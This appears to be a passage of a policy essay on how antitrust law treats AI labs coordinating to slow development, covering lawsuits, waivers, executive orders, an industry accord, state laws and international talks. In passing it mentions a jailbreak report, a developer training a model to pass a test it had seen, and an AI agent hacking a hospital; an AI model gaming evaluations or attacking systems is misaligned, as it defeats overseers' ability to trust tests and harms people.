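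Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. The scale of the possible harm is the stronger reason, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether judges agreed.

A pause would be easier to defend legally if the labs tied it to joint research. Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a genuine collaboration needs to work. Two labs studying a dangerous capability together might agree not to release models with that capability until they finished the study. Such research could justify a short pause on particular models, but hardly a general limit on the rate of progress.

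Felstead's most awkward finding is that the terms needed to make a pause credible would also be evidence against it in court. No lab will stop unless it can check that the others have stopped. An effective agreement would therefore need precise terms, and would require labs to notify each other, submit to inspection and accept penalties for leaving early. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that members of a secret cartel agreed to anything, but they could cite the written terms of a pause. A vaguer understanding would be harder to challenge in court but easier to cheat on.

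### Lobbying together

Rivals have much more freedom when they ask the government for rules. Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, they may lobby together even for a law that would harm their competitors.

The first case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), came out of the same rivalry between trains and trucks that Stigler studied. A group of railways hired a public relations firm to campaign against trucking companies, partly through material that seemed to come from independent groups. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railways wanted only to destroy their competitors.

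In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage at companies that sold coal to a federal power authority. Small mines could hardly afford that wage, but the Court protected the request too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore meet in private, agree on a bill whose testing rules would burden smaller labs, and lobby for it together. They could also jointly ask for an antitrust exemption. They would face a far greater legal risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down without going through Congress.

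The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields joint lobbying from antitrust law, does not protect companies that restrict competition to pressure the government. In 1983, about 100 Washington lawyers whom the city paid to defend poor clients refused new cases until it raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. Labs that jointly stopped work until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

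The protection for lobbying does not cover private standards bodies either. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire-safety association whose electrical code many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat this as lobbying because the association was private and included people with a financial interest in the result. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create without government oversight could face similar claims if its tests favoured its founders.

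The doctrine has a mixed effect on the diversity of voices in AI policy. It gives labs that want to slow down a legal reason to approach Congress together, but they may settle their differences in private first. Competition law does not remedy this loss of open disagreement, because it protects competition in markets, not political debate.

Unions, customers and small developers have the same right to lobby jointly, though Stigler's reasoning suggests that large companies will find it easier to organise and pay for a campaign. A ban on joint lobbying would probably be worse, because it would also stop small companies from lobbying through associations, and judges would have to decide which requests to the government were too selfish to allow.

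### The subscribers' lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, a court may have to decide when public talk about slowing down becomes an agreement. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

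The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the confirmation came on 15 September, when Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

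They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver, and argue that the companies asked for permission because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it shows intent. This inference is weak, because a careful company also asks when it doesn't know whether something is legal. But the judge could still consider the request, because in *Pennington* the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct.

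The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because motive is no defence under the per se rule. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. Their case therefore doesn't challenge the petitioning of government that the Noerr–Pennington doctrine protects.

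The case is weakest on whether the companies have made an agreement at all. Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress, but the companies have not published a joint limit, a start date or a penalty. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, which could mean only sharing test results. A favourable reply from Musk is not obviously a promise that SpaceXAI will slow down.

But public statements can be enough to begin a case. Passengers sued Delta and AirTran over baggage fees that both introduced in late 2008, after executives had discussed such fees on calls with investors. A judge let the case go ahead in 2010, but the passengers lost in 2017 because they could not rule out that each airline had decided separately. The passengers could show that both airlines had charged the fee, whereas the AI subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, too soon to show that any lab had slowed down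 because of it.

Their loss is also hard to measure. They say slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, which is the same kind of loss the buyer suffered in the earlier example, when both companies paused. To put a figure on it, they would have to show which models the labs would otherwise have released, and when. Anthropic has since released a more capable model, and it acted alone when it delayed training in November.

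By early December the press had reported no ruling. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*. If that fails, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about what the labs discussed in the weeks before the essay. Even labs that expect to win may be less willing to cooperate with each other if they might have to hand over such messages.

### Routes to legal certainty

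Labs could seek legal protection in several ways, but agencies can offer much less than Congress.

| Route | Who provides it | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No | Only as a statement that the department doesn't plan to sue |
| Cooperative research law | Congress, in an existing act | No, but it can limit damages | Probably not |
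| New collaboration guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | No | Only as a statement of how the agencies would judge it |
| Narrow waiver | Congress, in a new act | Yes | If Congress included it |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress, in a new act | Largely | Yes |

A company that wants a business review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department. The department can answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear that the department would decline to say may have kept labs from asking. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions. The process can be quick. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer questions about cooperation against COVID-19 within seven days.

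The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the agencies can also limit damages to actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the subscription example. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause probably wouldn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products. Felstead proposes an amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

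The act also covers organisations that write technical standards, if their procedures are open and balance different interests. A closed group of leading labs would not qualify. Even if it did, the act would protect the organisation but not the companies taking part.

Under guidelines issued in 2000 and no longer in force, the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration between competitors if its members had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for the joint one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which together receive 95 per cent of business API spending, would have failed the first test. They might have come closer to passing the second, since Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all do their own research. Neither test protected agreements that were illegal per se.

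The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, and opened a joint inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026. In a comment to the inquiry, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, meaning a class of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. It noted that a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information was not withdrawn, but argued that the statement is better suited to sharing information about internet addresses than about jailbreaks.

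Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, made a similar request in a comment for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He wanted more certainty for standards and safety testing but would exclude bare agreements on price or output from any safe harbour, so even this sympathetic proposal would not protect a general slowdown. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

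### The case for and against a waiver

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Officials can promise not to sue, but they generally can't stop others from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. A waiver that protected labs from lawsuits by their customers would need a new act of Congress or an existing one, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve some voluntary agreements.

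Congress has granted narrow exemptions before, as in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed companies to exchange warnings about cyber threats and help each other respond. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would allow the same for the risks of frontier models, while letting the agencies ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in an annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted an exemption for AI companies when the subscribers sued in September.

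The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned about companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) makes clear that this was his personal opinion. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's view of that request under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

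Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber did not publish their number, so the result shows only what a selected group thought.

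Their preferred answer, clear guidance from the agencies, suits safety testing better than it suits the Chamber's question. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, guidance would give labs most of the confidence they need to share warnings and test each other's models. It would help much less with a joint slowdown, because the agencies can't overrule *Professional Engineers* or prevent subscribers from suing. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition at all.

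Labs that want to slow down together therefore need Congress, which could either set the pace itself or let them set it. If a law required every developer to stop when a model reached a certain level of danger, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Legislators would have to defend the threshold in public, and smaller developers and customers could argue about it before it became law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A temporary waiver might pass sooner, which matters if Amodei is right about how little time there is, but it would let the companies that benefit from it choose the pace.

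### European and British law

American permission would not protect the labs abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A pact to hold back better AI models would probably be compared to that case.

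European law gives companies a clearer way to defend an agreement. They have to show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, although they supplied more than 90 per cent of the market. It counted both lower electricity bills for buyers and less pollution for everyone as benefits. Labs could argue that preventing a disaster is a similar benefit, but they would need evidence that a pause reduced the danger and that no milder restriction would be enough.

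British law has nearly the same prohibition and the same conditions for an exception. The Competition and Markets Authority has gone further for agreements to fight climate change, counting benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product. It has no equivalent policy for AI. British ministers can also exempt an agreement by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Ministers could in principle give AI developers the kind of waiver that Amodei requested, though it would not protect them from lawsuits by American subscribers.

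## When a few governments decide

Companies that want to slow down together need a government's permission, and very few governments can give it. Almost all frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so officials in those two countries can settle questions without a vote from any other country.

Governments can narrow debate even where companies compete. Suppose ten developers with equal market shares (an HHI of only 1,000) competed fiercely, but one official decided which of their models could be sold and kept the reasons secret. Buyers could still use one seller's offer to bargain with another. But researchers, unions and small companies would have no proposal to comment on, and a developer that wanted approval for its next model would hesitate to criticise the official.

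### Early access by executive order

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation. On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified process to test how good AI models are at cyberattacks. If a model is capable enough, the agency's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer pick together. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

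Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public gets it. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' head start can last. In principle, the government and a developer could restrict a powerful model to a small group indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman soon urged companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

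AI developers are also the only outsiders with a role in designing the framework for these reviews. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but others would decide what those organisations receive.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed how much the government could do without a licensing law. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. To be sure of complying,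 Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including American customers. It restored access 19 days later, on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was based on no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and rival, may have reported a real danger, as a responsible company should. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell how serious a competitor's report must be to get a product taken off the market.

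OpenAI was next. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and the release followed the next day.

Adam Conner sets out these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because any developer would hesitate to refuse a request after what happened to Anthropic. The argument is persuasive, though the GPT-5.6 release doesn't prove that OpenAI gave in to a threat. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, since it published its own proposals for governing frontier AI on the day of the executive order, and one of its executives told Politico that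 the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

### A framework the public can't read

The executive order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

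Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies could join a clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal basis for these arrangements. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records was a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

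The government withheld the framework itself under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal or privileged documents. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. The claim about internal documents is harder to accept if companies have read the framework. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters between the department and Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. The AI companies at the August meeting also had their own interests, though a court could find their situation different enough that the ruling doesn't apply.

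None of this explains why the government can't publish the rules around the tests, such as who can be a trusted partner and how a developer can appeal. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release.

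Secrecy also limits who can take part. For an ordinary federal regulation, an agency usually publishes a proposal and anyone can respond. Civil society groups had no chance to comment on the framework, while several of the companies it covers discussed a draft in person. When agencies do invite comments, these groups tend to cite more evidence than businesses do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the six executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

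The main text is a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also tries to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
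3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, penalties or deadlines, though it leaves open turning the steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he might appoint a board of about ten people to oversee it.

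Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it. Nobody signed on behalf of smaller developers, customers, workers or the states.

Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports in Semafor and Politico that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. This is much clearer evidence of corporate influence than a congressman's endorsement of a petition, because the head of a company wrote the first draft of a document that the president signed within about a week.

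But the document requires little of the companies, which were already doing some of what it contains or had promised to. It sets no limit on the pace of development, which may be why Zuckerberg, who had refused to join an industry cartel, was willing to write it. Each company would work with its own auditor, so the auditors could depend on the companies for business.

Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will be an example of what Yew and Judge call backburning, in which voluntary safety work removes the pressure for a law.

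### Can Washington overrule the states?

American states have kept making their own decisions about AI, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down, so the administration's December 2025 order works indirectly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state AI laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach. The department was then to refer those laws to a task force that could challenge them in court. The order singled out Colorado's legislation as "onerous".

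Congress had already rejected a more direct route. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected in a letter, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in 2026 to pass its own rules on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. A federal law could meet that request and still override some state laws, so the 2025 letter is better evidence that the states object to preemption.

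Federal bills since then have taken different approaches. The Center for American Progress cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to govern frontier models. The Next Web reported in October that the draft bill Anthropic circulated would have overridden some state laws, but that the company promised to rewrite that part.

Meanwhile, three large states have passed their own laws. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026.

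| State | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

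These laws show that states, as well as the federal government, can make rules for AI developers. Someone who failed to persuade Congress to require audits could succeed in Illinois. But the three laws are closely related, and Anthropic supported all of them, so they don't represent three different approaches. None of them lets a state block a dangerous model.

Companies complain that fifty different sets of state rules would be unworkable. If adapting to each state's law cost $200,000, adapting to all fifty would cost $10 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a start-up could not. This burden on start-ups is a fair argument against conflicting laws that apply to every business, but a weaker one against New York's law, which covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

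A better argument for preemption is that a national company usually has to follow the strictest rule it faces. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the country's population, yet its audits may in practice apply to models that everyone uses. People in other states, who had no vote on this, may not mind a published audit, but they would have more reason to object if one state could delay a model for the whole country.

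### Do elected governments answer the worry about private power?

In June the government stopped Anthropic from selling its best models, which no customer or competitor could have done. That should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that a few companies will become too powerful to control. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

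A government that can delay a model's release can also use that power to demand concessions unrelated to safety, warns the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. If a new model would earn $50 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $1.5 billion. The developer would rather accept any condition that cost less, such as changing how the model answers political questions. This would be true even if the government had no legal right to ask, since a lawsuit would probably take longer than the delay.

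Conner imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or approving one company's model while holding back a rival's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules it might happen without anyone finding out. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

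Companies don't necessarily lose from this arrangement. Just Security argues that firms with good access to the White House may gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than by seeking a comprehensive law, and that official backing helps them keep competitors out. Anthropic's experience shows that the arrangement can hurt even a leading company, and a small developer would have less money for lawyers and fewer chances to meet officials.

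Elections are a weak check on such decisions. In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Later that month, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Voters who disagree can punish his party, but as with Stigler's oil quota, most of them will vote on other issues. Large donors can concentrate on the one issue they care about. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) records that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. That doesn't show that the money bought anything, and Anthropic signed the same accord despite its bad relations with the White House.

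Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the June order as the basis for a workable system and regrets only that it isn't mandatory. Just Security's argument implies that a mandatory version would make the insiders' advantages permanent. They could both be right, depending on what else the law contained. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to reverse the decision. Under rules like those, the government could have acted just as quickly in June, and Anthropic, its customers and its critics could all have seen the reasons and contested them. Without such rules, power becomes concentrated in the government as well as in the companies whose power it is supposed to control.

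### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, for instance if one country's AI agent hacked a hospital in the other, but it doesn't commit either side to slow AI development.

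Trump showed little interest in working further with China on AI safety. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked a week after the visit, saying the United States was ahead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the remarks as a rejection of wider cooperation.

China is also taking more control over who gets its technology. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or an app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

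That exemption matters to other countries because a government that loses access to an American model, as foreigners did in June, can turn to a Chinese open-weight one. The Chinese model is like the second supplier in the earlier bargaining example, which keeps the price at 30 instead of 60. If the United States and China agreed to restrict open models, they might have sound safety reasons, but all other countries would lose their outside option at once.

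One argument for leaving such an agreement to two governments is that there are fewer relationships to manage. If every pair of governments has to settle its differences, two governments have one relationship to manage and twenty have 190. The two also have authority over nearly every frontier developer, so their agreement could cover most of what matters today. Each can watch the other with satellites and intelligence agencies, and already knows where many of the largest data centres are.

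Arms control offers some support. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The treaty lasted three decades. When Trump withdrew in 2019, the official reason was Russian cheating, but he also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles.

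### Countries outside the frontier

An agreement between two powers may last only as long as other countries can't do what it forbids. Suppose the United States and China capped the training of new models, and a third country could gain 10 units of benefit by hosting developers who wanted to avoid the cap. If the extra danger did 2 units of harm to that country, it would still gain 8 by hosting them. It would get most of the agreement's safety benefits whether or not it complied, so only an incentive that depended on compliance could change its decision. Access to models or chips would be enough if it were worth more than 8, as would a penalty of more than 8.

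For now the two powers could rely on penalties. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and few other countries could assemble enough chips for a frontier model without their help. But if the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls a thousandfold in five years, as the Center for a New American Security once projected, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million. The number of countries that had to cooperate would grow quickly, and some might be less willing to do so if no one had consulted them.

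Two governments drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had to offer other countries something before most would sign. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Other countries then won changes, including a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined. India, which considered the treaty discriminatory, did not join, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

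Some countries without a leading developer have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A two-power agreement that depended on controlling hardware would need help from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Most countries have no such advantage and have to rely on international meetings.

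The AI summits include more governments but don't give them much control. Britain invited 28 countries, including China, Kenya and Brazil, to the first summit in 2023. The host shapes the agenda, and the name has changed with the hosts, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. As more countries gained a say, attention moved from catastrophic risks towards investment and development. People who worry most about those risks may regret that shift, but many of the newcomers wanted it, and the summits would not be very diverse if newcomers' views counted only when they matched the founders'. The summits' declarations are not binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris.

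The United Nations has gone furthest in distributing seats among countries. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from any one country. Americans and Chinese together can therefore hold at most four seats, or 10 per cent. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the panel can only summarise evidence and can't make a developer hand over unpublished test results. Its members may know less about the newest models than the officials in Washington who see them before release.

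Many governments want more than this. At the United Nations in September 2026, developing countries called for a bigger say in how AI develops, and Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and institutions and add specific duties later. This lets many countries join early, but the process is slow. The UN climate convention, for example, dates from 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005, without the United States.

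## Ways to coordinate on safety without excluding others

The UN climate convention took thirteen years to produce binding limits. If Amodei is right that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, anything that slow would come too late. Three labs could reach a private understanding much faster, but almost everyone else would have no part in it. Most proposals lie somewhere in between, and four questions help to compare them:

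1. Does the arrangement reduce the race dynamic, so that a careful developer doesn't lose ground to a careless one?
2. Who has a seat, and who chooses them?
3. Can outsiders see the decisions and contest them?
4. Does it leave buyers with alternatives?

Policies that advance one goal often set back another. Breaking up the largest labs would give buyers more choice but could make the race between developers closer. A secret pact among those labs might slow the race but would do badly on all the other goals.

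### Talks under government supervision

Hanley and Rao consider the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they still propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, could serve this purpose. It lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" under government supervision, with limited protection from antitrust law. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make vessels available to the Defense Department in an emergency.

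According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), the president may consult industry, finance, agriculture, labour "and other interests" only after finding that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. A government official chairs the meetings where companies draft an agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC take part. Officials must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and accept written comments. Anyone interested may attend unless the subject is confidential.

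An agreement takes effect only if the official in charge certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would work. It lapses after five years unless both repeat those findings. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust lawsuits, including those from its customers. The company must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it was trying to break antitrust law.

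Congress added many of these procedures in 1975. According to a memo to President Gerald Ford, now in the Ford Library, they were meant to give the agreements "the least possible anti-competitive impact".

The rules on records would make the biggest difference to AI. For advisory committees under section 708, the U.S. Code requires a verbatim transcript, which goes to the Justice Department and the FTC. The public can read it, apart from classified material, trade secrets and anything another law protects. There is no exception for internal documents, which was one of the government's grounds for withholding its framework for reviewing AI models. That framework came out of much less formal contacts. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret work on safety measures, with companies proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal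 contracts.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is still in force. Nearly all of the act was due to expire in September 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that Congress had made the antitrust protection permanent. On 11 June 2026, President Trump made a finding about munitions using the wording that section 708 requires, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

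The procedure can be slow, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, held a meeting in May 2020 to develop an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. Companies then needed narrower "plans of action" for particular products. The first, for masks, gloves and other protective equipment, came in December, almost nine months after Trump declared a national emergency. Medical distributors had already obtained a business review letter from the Justice Department in early April, within days of asking, but it did not protect them from private lawsuits.

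The pandemic agreement was also meant to increase supply. An AI agreement to share test results or defend against a common threat would fit the act fairly well, because the act's definition of national defence includes preparing for emergencies. An agreement to develop less would be harder to justify. The section's heading in the U.S. Code includes the phrase "expansion of production capacity and supply", which subscribers suing over a slowdown would surely cite.

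Even a lawful agreement would bind only the companies that joined. Zuckerberg could refuse, and Moonshot would be outside it altogether. The president could invite unions, hospitals and small developers but wouldn't have to. A five-year term is also long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. Officials can end an agreement early, though, and the companies lose their protection from then on.

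Supervised talks would therefore be better for coordinating safety testing and warnings than for agreeing on a general slowdown. They would be much easier to watch than private talks, but the public would depend on officials who might want the same thing as the companies.

### Common rules and the people who check them

A law that applies to every developer doesn't require rivals to trust each other. In the earlier example with companies A and B, a penalty of 2 for cutting corners made it worthwhile for each company to be careful, whatever the other did. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls for uniform, enforceable standards so that companies can keep competing without a race to the bottom.

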